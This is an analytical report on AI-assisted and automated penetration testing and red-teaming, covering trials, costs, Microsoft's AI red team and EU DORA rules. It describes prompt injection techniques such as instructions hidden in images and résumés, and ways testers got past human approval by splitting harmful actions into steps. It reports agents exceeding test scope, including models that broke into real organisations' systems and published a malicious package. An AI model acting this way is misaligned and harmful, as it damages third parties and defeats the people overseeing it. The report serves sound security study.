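Many human testers already use AI. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 61% of practitioners use it in red-team work, up from 33% a year earlier. All 536 respondents came from organisations that were using AI or planning to, so the share among all security teams is probably lower. The question is also broad, so a tester who attacks by hand and lets a chatbot draft the recommendations may count as a user. Help with writing up remediation steps was the benefit that users named most often.

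The 61% measures testing *with* AI, not testing *of* AI. The survey comes closer to measuring testing of AI in a question about security teams' role in governing AI, where 30% named AI security assessments and penetration testing. That is far below Cobalt's 77%, possibly because respondents had to choose a single main activity, as the four published answers add up to 91%. Many who chose another answer may also test AI.

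SANS Institute (2026) lists XBOW, which sells an autonomous pentesting agent, among the survey's 14 sponsors, but some of the results are unfavorable to such products. The most common worry about AI in red-teaming, at 52%, was that automated attacks would damage live systems, and about two-thirds of practitioners said an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year.

### Trials on AI products

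Two comparisons on language models favour automation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least part of their attack on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, against 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though often only a handful of users had automated their attacks.

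Users chose their own method, so this was not an experiment. Mulla and colleagues, who work for Dreadnode, the company that runs the platform, had to infer from the logs who had used automation. They first labelled sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and sessions of more than 1,000 as automated, then used a classifier and language models to sort the rest. A visitor who made three attempts and lost interest would therefore count as manual and lower the manual success rate, while anyone who wrote a program had probably decided to persist. Part of the 22-point difference must come from persistence. Comparing users who spent the same time on the same challenge would be fairer.

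Software can also keep trying for longer than people. One automated session failed 613 times before it succeeded, and few people would have carried on that long. Successful manual attacks were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones, but this is mostly because people solved easy challenges by hand before it was worth writing a program.

Purely automated attacks succeeded 76.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for attacks that mixed manual and automated methods. Mixing the methods may not have caused the lower rate, since many of these attackers may have turned to automation only after failing by hand. The data cover February 2024 to March 2025, and both the attackers' tools and the target models have changed a great deal since.

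A much stronger automated attacker appeared in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. It attacked a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. The attacker earned rewards for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned them for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new attacks. The training took roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its main models.

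OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios it had not seen in training, taken from a competition in late 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the system succeeded against the model GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but the human and automated testers did not do quite the same job. Each scenario came with a human-written attack, which the researchers removed and replaced with a new one. GPT-Red could test drafts on the target before submitting a final version. Without testing drafts, OpenAI's ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people. It did much better when it could test them, and GPT-Red did better still. The 13% seems to be the success rate of finished competition entries, which may be well below what a paid team would achieve with a week on each scenario.

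*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate that is meaningful only for a stated threat, which specifies a particular kind of attacker with particular access. Success rates for human and automated testers can't simply be ranked if they come from exercises with different rules.

A bigger limit is that people had already chosen the scenarios, the goals and where each attack would go. In a real assessment, somebody has to notice that an online shop's assistant writes summaries for support staff before anyone can attack through them. Wallace and colleagues write that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not. This is the most plausible version of the claim that people find what automated testers miss, but their trial did not measure it.

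GPT-Red also attacked a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three goals that people had set for it, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

Firms cannot buy GPT-Red, because OpenAI keeps it separate from the models it releases. The results for GPT-5.5 matter more to buyers, since they suggest that a widely available model can beat human competition entries if it can practice first. OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party red-teamers alongside GPT-Red. It has an interest in how both the attacker and the defending models perform, since it built GPT-Red and uses it to promote the safety of its newer models.

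Libraries of human-written attacks may also become outdated quickly. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted every human-written attack from the competition, but GPT-Red still succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts in the same scenarios. Testing GPT-5.6 with only the old human-written attacks would have missed these remaining vulnerabilities.

### Trials on ordinary networks

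The other head-to-head trials used conventional networks, so they measure how well agents do a pentester's traditional job rather than how well they test chatbots. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional had up to ten hours. The researchers scored findings for severity and technical difficulty.

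One version of ARTEMIS, the agent built for the study, came second overall, and a cheaper version came seventh. Nine of the better version's 11 submissions were valid, compared with six of the cheaper version's 11 and 69 of the professionals' 71. Existing agents did much worse. Three found nothing, two of them because they refused the task.

The professionals and ARTEMIS each missed something the other found. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS missed because it could not use a graphical interface properly. ARTEMIS broke into an older server that the professionals had given up on when their browsers would not open it. When Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that only people had found, it found all four at least once, which suggests that it had struggled to recognise where to look. This is consistent with GPT-Red's success once people had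 told it where to attack.

The trial was small and shorter than a typical pentest, which lasts one or two weeks. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The models behind ARTEMIS date from 2025. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports a similar result from models from summer 2025. It also describes an agent that broke into 10 of 13 machines in a live hacking competition and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 participants, but failed on both machines in the hardest category.

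*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a better-controlled trial. The researchers paired 40 people by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI assistant. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same artificial company network. The researchers also ran the same AI alone, once.

| | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
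| Number of runs | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Average valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 26.8 | 66.0 | 76 |
| Runs with findings on the internal network | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Runs with out-of-scope actions | 2 | 15 | 1 |
| Total out-of-scope actions | 8 | 505 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both more findings and a higher score. This is good evidence that the AI helped, because it was assigned at random. It probably helped weaker testers most. Half the people without AI had two findings or fewer, but the highest score in the trial, 158, also came from someone without AI.

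The AI alone had more findings than the average person in either group, but none on the internal network, where a real company would keep its most valuable data. Yu and colleagues conclude that getting deeper into a network is difficult without a person. The AI was run only once, which is too little to show this. If it had the same 65% chance of reaching the internal network as an assisted person, a single run would still fail about a third of the time.

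The logs of what the people did provide better evidence. The 20 assisted testers stepped in 1,131 times, each about once every eight and a half minutes. When one tester's AI reported that it had run out of options, the tester told it to keep looking, and it later reached the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

The trial also shows how far people and machines find different flaws. The two groups of people found 120 distinct flaws between them:

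- 46 appeared in both groups.
- 58 appeared only among people with AI.
- 16 appeared only among people without it, including ten of high severity and one critical.

The full catalogue has 128 flaws, so the AI working alone must have found eight that none of the 40 people reported. People without AI found some flaws that AI users missed, but the reverse happened more than three times as often.

AI may also make testers more alike. Of the 13 assisted people who reached the internal network, 12 got in at the same point. Two people without AI got in by a different route, which no assisted tester used successfully. If a firm's staff, its consultants and its scanner all rely on the same model, they may miss the same vulnerabilities. This is a reason to keep some testing independent of AI, or at least to use more than one model.

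Yu and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash partly because it rarely refused authorised attack work. It was not among the strongest models available. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that in British government tests another general-purpose model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Agents built on the best models of late 2026 would probably do better than either trial suggests. However, the simulation had no human competitors, so it doesn't show whether these agents would beat good professionals on a live network.

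### What a finding costs

Estimates of the savings from automation range from none to enormous, depending on which human work they include. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) estimates the cost of attempting 54 hacking challenges at $109 for an agent and $17,218 for human experts. The human cost is based on about 355 hours of work at $48.54 an hour. The challenges were puzzles with known answers, and nobody had to agree a scope with a customer, check a doubtful finding or explain the results.

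Lin and colleagues provide more realistic figures. They advertise a cost of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS against $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour. The table below uses their hourly figures and the valid findings from the first ten hours. The last column adds the cost of a person paid $60 an hour only to watch the agent.

| Tester | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding | With a full-time watcher |
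|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, second place | 9 | $66 | $132 |
| ARTEMIS, seventh place | 6 | $30 | $130 |
| Average professional | 6.9 | $87 | – |
| First-placed professional | 13 | $46 | – |

The watcher is a real expense. In the trial, a member of the research team observed the agents at all times and could shut them down, and a member of the university's IT department monitored the network. With one watcher for each agent, both versions cost more per finding than the average professional. If one person could safely watch four agents, the figures would fall to about $82 and $55. Any saving therefore depends on how many agents one person can supervise, which neither trial tested.

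The $60 figure is based on an average salary, but a consultancy charges customers more than it pays its staff. Findings also differ in value, so a route into the payroll system may be worth more than a list of minor flaws, even if it costs more to find.

AI assistance looks like better value than full automation in the trial by Yu and colleagues. Participants received about $150 each, and the AI added about 5% to that. At those rates, each valid finding cost about $27 without AI and $10 with it. Because the payment was a research fee, the ratio between these costs is more informative than the amounts.

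In the same trial, reviewers also had to check 411 possible findings from the AI-assisted group and 139 from the unassisted group. They rejected 25.5% of the AI-assisted group's findings and about 19% of the other group's. This works out to about 1.34 checks per valid finding with AI and 1.24 without, a difference of only 8%. Checking takes nearly three times as long overall, mainly because there are more real flaws to confirm. A firm that already can't keep up with repairs may still receive more findings than it can use.

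### What automated testers need from people

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with pentesting experience, nearly all of whom answered from mainland China. Most (85%) thought people should still take part even if AI could complete a whole pentest alone. Their most common reason was to control risk and keep the test within safe limits (66%), followed by checking results (54%). Only 41% mentioned decisions about where to attack.

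The errors that reviewers found in the trial show why checking matters. One AI-assisted report described a suspected flaw as an account takeover, although nobody had taken over an account. Another named the wrong machine, so a developer who trusted it would have looked for the flaw in the wrong place.

However, an agent can exceed its limits even with a person present. Three-quarters of the AI-assisted testers in the trial had at least one out-of-scope action. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505 out-of-scope actions, but even without those four and their partners, 11 of 16 assisted testers had at least one, compared with 2 of 16 testers without AI. In one case the AI listed a forbidden network among several options, the tester picked it, and the AI treated the choice as permission. Lin and colleagues saw no out-of-scope actions, perhaps because the people watching their agents had no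 other job.

AI companies had more serious trouble with their own tests in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. The incidents happened during exercises to measure the models' hacking ability, not during pentests for customers. The models had to find information hidden in a fictional company, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

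The same two problems in the test set-up caused all four incidents. The models were told that they had no internet access, but an error had left the test environment connected. They also weren't told which systems they were allowed to attack. In one incident, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. A third model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

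Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After a longer investigation, it now says the models acted recklessly and interpreted the evidence that they were on the real internet in a biased way. Clear instructions and a closed network would solve the problem if the set-up were its only cause, but instructions may not be enough if the models also tend to explain away signs of danger.

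When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

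Anthropic also noticed the incidents late. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the first three incidents, which dated back to April. It found the January incident in August. By the end of July, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusions.

Live monitoring worked better in a separate case, detecting out-of-scope activity in days instead of months. OpenAI (2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, whose written scope named the permitted networks and several forbidden systems but did not tell the agents how they could use the open internet. The institute later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. Its monitoring picked up the activity three days after the tests began, and staff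 contained it within about an hour.

OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* sets out what testing platforms should do to avoid such problems. It came out in April 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their incidents. It governs how an autonomous tester operates and leaves the choice of tests to other guides. OWASP lists 173 requirements in eight areas, three of which bear directly on the incidents:

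- Scope enforcement has 26 requirements, beginning with written rules for the test that the platform must validate.
- Safety controls have 20, including ways to limit damage, undo changes and shut the agent down.
- Human oversight has 19, including points where the agent must wait for a person's approval.

Astra's *OWASP APTS*, a guide by a company that sells pentests, explains that under the standard the platform must enforce the permitted scope while the agent runs, and safety limits must work outside the model, so that neither relies on the model obeying its instructions. Yu and colleagues recommend the same after their trial, for instance by having the network block every address that isn't on the approved list. Such a block would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, whatever the models believed about their surroundings.

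The standard is still at version 0.1.0, and its existence doesn't show that any product complies with it. A draft on the Cloud Security Alliance's site says that buyers and auditors can't consistently tell verifiable claims about autonomous pentesting from marketing. It proposes that each system declare what it did, under what conditions and with what evidence. Until such rules are in use, buyers have to write their own limits into the contract. Another Cloud Security Alliance page advises them to insist on an emergency stop, human approval for risky actions and explicit terms on liability for the agent's actions.

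Each approval uses some of the time that automation is meant to save. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, just over half of the testers' interventions were replies to the AI, about one every 16 minutes for each person. Someone supervising four such agents would answer a question about every four minutes, and would have little time to notice that one of them had entered a network it was not allowed to touch.

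## Microsoft's AI red team and what human-led testing costs

Microsoft's AI red team attacks the company's AI products before customers can use them. Its published accounts show what work a firm would be paying for if it bought more human-led testing. People decide which harms to look for and judge the results, while software repeats the attacks. Two specialists testing one product for two weeks every quarter would work 640 hours a year, which would cost about $38,000 at salary rates and perhaps $160,000 from a consultancy. Scarce skills and other priorities seem to keep firms from doing more of this testing at least as much as money does, although the evidence is indirect.

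### The team and the products it tests

According to Microsoft, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed its AI red team in 2018 from cybersecurity experts who used traditional methods to look for weaknesses. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the team also had a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist. Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, says in Microsoft Research's *AI Testing and Evaluation* that studying cognitive neuroscience helped her because attacking a chatbot involves a lot of manipulation and social engineering. Microsoft has a separate red team for cybersecurity, but the two work together more closely now that AI agents combine both kinds of risk.

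*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is the main account of the work. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, the team covered those 100 products in 80 operations from 2021 onwards. The operations averaged about 20 a year, though most probably came after Microsoft began adding chatbots to its products in 2023. Only 24% of the products were models. The rest were applications and features (45%), plugins (16%) and copilots, Microsoft's name for AI assistants (15%).

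Westerhoff says the team concentrates on new kinds of harm, and that many other people at Microsoft work on a product's security during its life. So even a company with a dedicated AI red team seems to reserve its specialists for the least familiar risks. A smaller firm could likewise pay people to test its first AI agent and use software to test its fifth simple chatbot.

### From threat model to repair

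Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each attack in five parts. The invented online shop from the first section, whose assistant pays small refunds, can illustrate them:

- The system is the assistant, together with the payment software it controls.
- The actor is a customer who wants money back for undamaged goods.
- The technique is to put written instructions inside a photograph.
- The weakness is that the model obeys text it finds in images.
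- The impact is a refund that the shop should not have paid.

The actor in this scheme can be an attacker or an ordinary customer who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot, so one team can use it to cover both security and safety.

Testers first ask which impacts would matter, then work back to the ways someone could cause them. The answer depends on where a company uses the model, since a mistake that is harmless in a story-writing tool could hurt someone if the same model summarises patient records. It also depends on what the model can do. A more capable model can have weaknesses that a simpler one lacks. For example, a model that can't read encoded text is safe from attacks hidden in it.

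The attacks are often simple. In one operation, a model that accepted both images and text usually refused harmful requests in the text, but often complied when testers wrote the same kind of request on the image. In another, the weak point of an AI video service was an outdated video-processing component, which an attacker could have used to reach internal systems. A tester who only typed prompts into the service would probably have missed it.

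The team then gives the product's developers examples of what went wrong. Westerhoff compares her team to a warning light, and the developers and platform engineers to mechanics. Other staff measure how widespread a problem is. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair, because a fix can fail or introduce a new weakness. A firm therefore has to budget for the repairs as well as the attacks.

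By the definitions in the first section, most of this is AI red-teaming rather than a red-team operation in the older sense, because the developers know about the test and nobody checks whether defenders notice an intruder. Some of the 42% in Cobalt's survey who planned more "red team operations" may have meant this kind of work, and others a covert attack on the whole company.

The paper gives neither the length nor the cost of an operation. One clue comes from 2023, when Microsoft said that dozens of experts had spent hundreds of hours probing its new Bing chatbot before release, in addition to the usual software security work. If "hundreds" means between 200 and 900, that equals about 2.5 to 11 weeks of full-time work by two people. Bing was one of Microsoft's most prominent launches, so a typical product probably got less.

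### What PyRIT automates

The team had too many products to test by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free and open toolkit for attacking AI systems. PyRIT supplies sets of hostile prompts and can rewrite them, for example by encoding them. It can also run whole conversations in which one model attacks another, score the replies, and repeat an attack many times to estimate how often it works.

A person still has to connect the tool to the product, define what counts as a failure and check doubtful scores. Microsoft has made some of this easier for other companies with its AI Red Teaming Agent, a public preview that uses PyRIT to run automated attacks on models and agents (Microsoft, 2025). A firm without a red team can therefore run many of the same attacks as Microsoft's, but it doesn't get the people who choose which attacks suit a product.

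### Which tasks need people

Bullwinkel and colleagues give three reasons for keeping people involved, starting with subject knowledge. A language model can usually recognise hate speech, but the team found models less reliable at judging answers about medicine, cybersecurity or chemical and biological weapons. This argument has probably weakened since January 2025, because models have become much better at specialist work, but a hospital would still want a doctor to decide which wrong answers could harm a patient.

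The second is cultural judgement. Most training and testing has focused on English. A phrase that is harmless in one country can be a serious insult in another, and translating a list of English prompts won't reveal an insult that has no English equivalent.

The third is judging how a reply would affect the person reading it. In one operation, the team examined how a chatbot responded to users in distress. Software can check whether the reply includes a helpline number, but judging whether it would make a grieving person feel worse is harder to automate.

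These are the views of experienced testers, not results from a trial. They fit the trials in the previous section, in which automated attackers did best once people had chosen the targets and goals. But two of the three reasons mostly concern safety. A firm that only wants to keep attackers out of its customer database needs someone who understands access permissions more than it needs a linguist or a psychologist.

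### How the work has changed

Siva Kumar told CSO Online that attacks developed for earlier machine-learning systems stopped working when GPT-4 arrived, so the team had to rebuild its tools. In 2019 he would have described his job as imitating hostile states, but by 2026 the team also imitated what it calls "a teenager with a potty mouth", because curious amateurs had discovered many of the important attacks.

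Agents have since complicated the work. In April 2025 the team published a list of ways agents can fail, based largely on interviews and predictions. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after a year of attacks on agents already in use. The testers succeeded most consistently at getting past human approval. Some approvers grew tired of requests and stopped reading them carefully. In other cases the testers split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless.

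Such findings lengthen operations because testers have to follow a whole task and watch how the people approving it behave. They are also evidence against treating human approval as a cheap substitute for testing.

On 27 July 2026, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance, which will bring outside specialists into tests that need particular languages, regional knowledge or technical skills. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* says that no single internal team can fully reproduce this expertise. The company has also made unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs. One lab received $25,000, according to NYU (2026). If the others received the same, the total would be $450,000, which is very little for a company of Microsoft's size. The gifts fund independent research, so they don't show what Microsoft pays its testers.

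### What other firms can buy

A firm without its own team can hire specialists for a fixed period. Snyk offers two packages for testing an AI agent, one lasting 6.5 days and the other 11.5. If one person did the work at an assumed price of $2,000 a day, the packages would cost $13,000 and $23,000. Many consultancies quote a price only after agreeing the scope, so a real quote could be far from either figure.

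A company can also pay outside researchers for each flaw they find. Digital Watch's *Microsoft offers $5 million for cloud and AI vulnerabilities* reports that Microsoft offered up to $5 million in one such contest, which covered cloud products as well as AI, after paying out $1.6 million in the previous one. A gap like this between offers and payments makes bounties hard to budget for, and the company still needs someone who can tell a real flaw from a mistaken report.

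The cheapest way to start is with software such as PyRIT, which has no licence fee. The firm still pays for the models that run the attacks and for the operators' time.

### A cost example

Suppose a company has one AI product. It can have two specialists test it for two weeks, four times a year, or use an automated tester continuously. The comparison depends on these assumptions:

- **Length:** two weeks means ten working days of eight hours.
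- **Employed specialists:** they cost $60 an hour, the salary-based figure from the trial by Lin and colleagues, which leaves out overheads.
- **Consultants:** they charge $250 an hour, or $2,000 a day. This is an invented round number.
- **Automated tester:** it costs $18 an hour to run, like the cheaper version of ARTEMIS, the agent in the same trial. An agent built to test chatbots could cost more or less.
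- **Frequency:** "continuous" means eight hours every night. The table adds a version that runs one night a week. Both schedules are invented.
- **Checking:** a specialist spends two hours on the results each working day (250 days a year), or two hours a week in the weekly version. This is also invented.
- **Left out:** licences, set-up and repairs. Nobody watches the agent overnight, which would be reasonable only on a closed copy of the product.

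| | Specialist hours a year | Agent hours a year | Cost with employed specialists | Cost with consultants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, two weeks, four times | 640 | 0 | $38,400 | $160,000 |
| Agent every night | 500 | 2,920 | $82,560 | $177,560 |
| Agent one night a week | 104 | 416 | $13,728 | $33,488 |

On these assumptions, running the agent every night costs more than the human tests, while running it weekly costs much less. The schedule affects the cost more than the choice between people and software does. The better version of ARTEMIS cost $59 an hour, and using it would add about $120,000 to the nightly option and $17,000 to the weekly one.

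If the agent cost a tenth as much to run, the nightly option would fall to about $35,000 with employed specialists and $130,000 with consultants. Checking would then make up 85% of the first total and 96% of the second. A firm could save more by grouping repeated findings before anyone reads them than by finding a cheaper model.

Human tests in this example leave gaps of about 11 weeks, so if a supplier changes the model just after one test, nobody examines the new version until the next quarter. A weekly scan would reach it within days, but might miss a flaw that can't be found without understanding how the business works. A sensible compromise for many firms would be a weekly scan and one two-person test a year, which would cost about $73,000 with consultants.

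Costs grow quickly with the number of products. Quarterly human tests of ten products would take 6,400 hours a year, or almost four full-time specialists working 1,700 hours each. Consultants would charge $1.6 million for the same work. A firm with that many products may have good reason to want stronger testing without planning to buy this much of it.

### Is the obstacle money, skills or priority?

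Reports disagree on whether security budgets are growing. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026) describes AI as the main reason for new spending within budgets that are hardly growing, although Cobalt and BCG both found increases. If budgets are flat, a firm can pay for red-teaming only by spending less on something else.

Some evidence suggests that human testing of AI is a low priority. More than half of the security chiefs BCG surveyed planned to spend more on cloud security, data security and threat intelligence. The publisher and training company O'Reilly surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026. Of these, 49% named data leaks through commercial AI tools among their main concerns, and only 11% named prompt injection (Markovic, 2026, *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*).

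A manager who worries about employees pasting files into chatbots would reasonably start with rules and approved tools. In the O'Reilly survey, 17% of respondents at firms with a comprehensive AI policy described unapproved use as widespread, compared with 35% at firms with a basic policy. The policies may not have caused the difference, but writing a policy costs less than hiring a red team.

O'Reilly's Mike Loukides thinks 11% is too low. He points to research in which roughly one résumé in a hundred contained hidden text meant to fool AI. At that rate, a company that receives 5,000 applications a year would get about 50 attempted attacks through its recruiting software alone. If he is right, some firms give this testing a low priority because they underestimate the risk, and a larger budget wouldn't change that.

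More surveys point to a skills shortage, though few of them concern testers. In O'Reilly's 2024 survey, 33.9% of technology professionals reported a shortage of AI security skills, particularly for prompt injection, and 38.9% reported a shortage of cloud skills (Alger, 2024, *More than one-third of tech professionals report AI skills shortage*). In Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), lack of knowledge ranked near the top of the obstacles to defending against AI-powered attacks, and budget ranked near the bottom. This is the most direct evidence that money isn't the main problem, but it isn't about testing, and Darktrace sells software to defend against such attacks.

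A survey by Pentera, which sells automated testing, also found that most security leaders lacked suitable skills and tools for protecting AI, according to Delimiter's *CISOs Lack Skills and Tools to Secure AI Systems, Report Finds*. O'Reilly sells training and Pentera sells an alternative to skilled staff, so both benefit when firms believe skills are scarce.

SecurityBrief UK's *AI security drives demand for faster pentesting models* (29 January 2026) reports a Cobalt survey of 150 security leaders, 23% of whom (about 35 people) cited pentesters' lack of specialised knowledge as a challenge. This referred to knowledge of modern technology in general, so the figure doesn't measure a shortage of AI testers. More relevantly, 37% would switch provider to get AI expertise. These leaders presumably think another provider has it, which suggests that the skills exist but are unevenly spread. Switching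 moves existing spending from one company to another, so it need not increase the total amount of testing.

Cobalt also reported from the same survey that only one-third of organisations regularly assessed the security of their AI. This is hard to believe, because its larger surveys put the share at 66% in 2025 and 77% in 2026. With 150 respondents, the margin of error is about 8 points, far too small to explain the difference. The leaders may have answered a stricter question. But the incorrect heading in Cobalt's 2025 report also says one-third, so the company may have repeated that mistake.

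Microsoft's alliance supports the skills explanation, since the company can afford to hire and still looks outside for expertise, but its needs are unusual. An online shop doesn't need a bioweapons specialist to test its refund assistant, and an experienced web pentester could learn much of what testing the assistant requires.

The obstacle probably depends on the size of the firm's AI business. A single two-person test at the assumed consultancy rate would cost $40,000, so a large company with one AI product that decides not to buy one more likely gives testing a low priority or lacks suitable testers. For a company with ten products, quarterly tests would cost $1.6 million, which is a serious expense. Researchers could separate these explanations by surveying firms that want stronger testing and asking whether anyone had requested money for human testers, whether management had approved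 it, and whether the firm had then found people to hire.

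## Finance rules that oblige firms to hire human red teams

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 law on the risks of financial firms' computer systems, obliges selected firms, including many of the EU's largest banks, to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Each firm must pay for a red team of experienced people, who secretly attack its live systems for at least 12 weeks using the methods of real attackers. These tests can include AI systems, but makers of AI products in general have no equivalent duty. The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to be secure and the most capable models to undergo adversarial testing, but it doesn't require human testers.

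Lawmakers made the tests compulsory because they doubted that enough firms would volunteer. *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT*, a page on the legal site Springlex, reproduces their reasoning. They argued that weaknesses stay undetected where no law requires testing, and that other parts of the financial sector were unlikely to adopt it "on a meaningful scale" by themselves.

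### Which firms must test

The detailed criteria are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). By default, the authority in charge of these tests must select:

- banks that regulators class as systemically important, globally or nationally
- payment firms that handled more than €150 billion of payments in each of the previous two years
- electronic-money firms above the same threshold, or with more than €40 billion of electronic money outstanding
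- central securities depositories and central counterparties, which hold securities and stand between the two sides of a trade
- the largest trading venues and insurers

The authority can exempt a firm on this list if the firm's risks and importance to the financial system don't justify a test. It can also add other kinds of firm, such as crypto companies, and ask a firm to test more or less often than every three years. Lawmakers intended only a small percentage of financial firms to bear the cost.

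### How a test proceeds

The procedure copies TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for red-team tests of financial firms. Firms can still follow that framework where it is consistent with the law.

| Phase | Main work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The firm proposes which functions to test and chooses the testers | Proposal due within 6 months of the authority's notice |
| Threat intelligence | Outside specialists study likely attackers and propose scenarios, and the firm picks at least three | Usually about 4 weeks |
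| Active test | Testers attack live systems | At least 12 weeks |
| Closure | Testers and defenders write reports and replay the attack together | Up to 10 weeks |
| Repair plan | The firm summarises the findings and plans the repairs | Within 8 weeks of the authority's confirmation that the reports are complete |

A firm that used all the time allowed and ran a 12-week attack would need about 60 weeks. This doesn't include the time testers spend planning the attack or the time the authority spends approving documents.

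Only a small "control team" inside the firm, its top management and the people running the test know about the test. The defenders find out afterwards, because they would be more alert than usual if they knew in advance. Testers who get stuck can ask the control team for a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. The test then continues from that point, so a strong outer defence doesn't hide weaknesses behind it.

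### Who may test, and what the authority does

An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration and red-team testing, and at least two more testers with two years each. The testers must supply five references and have insurance against their own negligence. The specialists who study likely attackers must always come from outside the firm.

The largest banks, which EU law classes as "significant", can use only external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but must hire external testers for every third test. The rules don't forbid AI tools, but a firm could hardly use software alone to meet the requirements on testers' experience.

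The authority assigns a test manager and at least one deputy to each test, who receive weekly progress reports during the attack. The authority approves the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan, and can stop a firm from hiring testers who don't qualify. At the end, it certifies that the test met the legal requirements, but not that the firm is secure. The certificate allows authorities in other EU countries to accept the result.

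### When AI systems fall within scope

DORA's testing articles cover AI that supports a critical or important function, though they don't mention AI by name. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, firms must identify all the "ICT systems, processes and technologies" behind these functions, including outsourced ones. Suppliers that support such functions must agree by contract to take part in the tests.

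Suppose a bank uses another company's AI model to decide which suspicious payments to block. Payments are a critical function, so the model belongs on the bank's list. The red team might still never attack it, because a single test need not cover every critical function, and a team that has to move €1 million out of the bank may find it easier to steal an employee's password. To make sure the team attacks the model, the bank could set the goal of getting it to release a payment it should have blocked. One of the chosen scenarios can also be based on a possible future threat, such as an attack on AI that criminals have not yet tried.

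DORA also requires all but the smallest firms to test every system behind a critical function at least once a year. The AI model would therefore be tested even if the red team ignored it, but the permitted methods include questionnaires and scans as well as pentests, so the yearly test need not involve anyone attacking the model.

The UK has a similar scheme called CBEST. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) lists greater reliance on AI among the reasons for the financial sector's growing exposure to cyber threats.

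### How the testers themselves use AI

In November 2026, CREST, an international body that accredits security testing firms, published research on companies that provide threat-led tests, based on a survey of 26 providers and two discussions with people from the industry. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, reports that 21 of the 26 providers (81%) use AI beyond experimentation. They use it most for reporting and assessment, then for gathering information about the target and preparing the test. These findings do not show how often the tests include a client's AI systems.

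Providers expect to use AI more, with 65% expecting it to support at least 40% of their testing tasks within a year. Yet 88% also foresee needing more testers with AI skills, according to 商傳媒's *資安滲透測試大舉導入AI 最新調查：全數業者仍嚴禁完全自動化* (2026), a Taiwanese press account. The survey covered only 26 providers, so each one accounts for almost 4 percentage points.

None of the eleven providers of regulated tests that answered a question about AI autonomy let AI carry out testing activities on its own, but one provider of commercial tests did. The 商傳媒 headline that all providers ban full automation is therefore wrong. Providers have good reason to be careful, because regulated tests run on live systems that process real payments, and autonomous agents have gone beyond their permitted targets in other tests.

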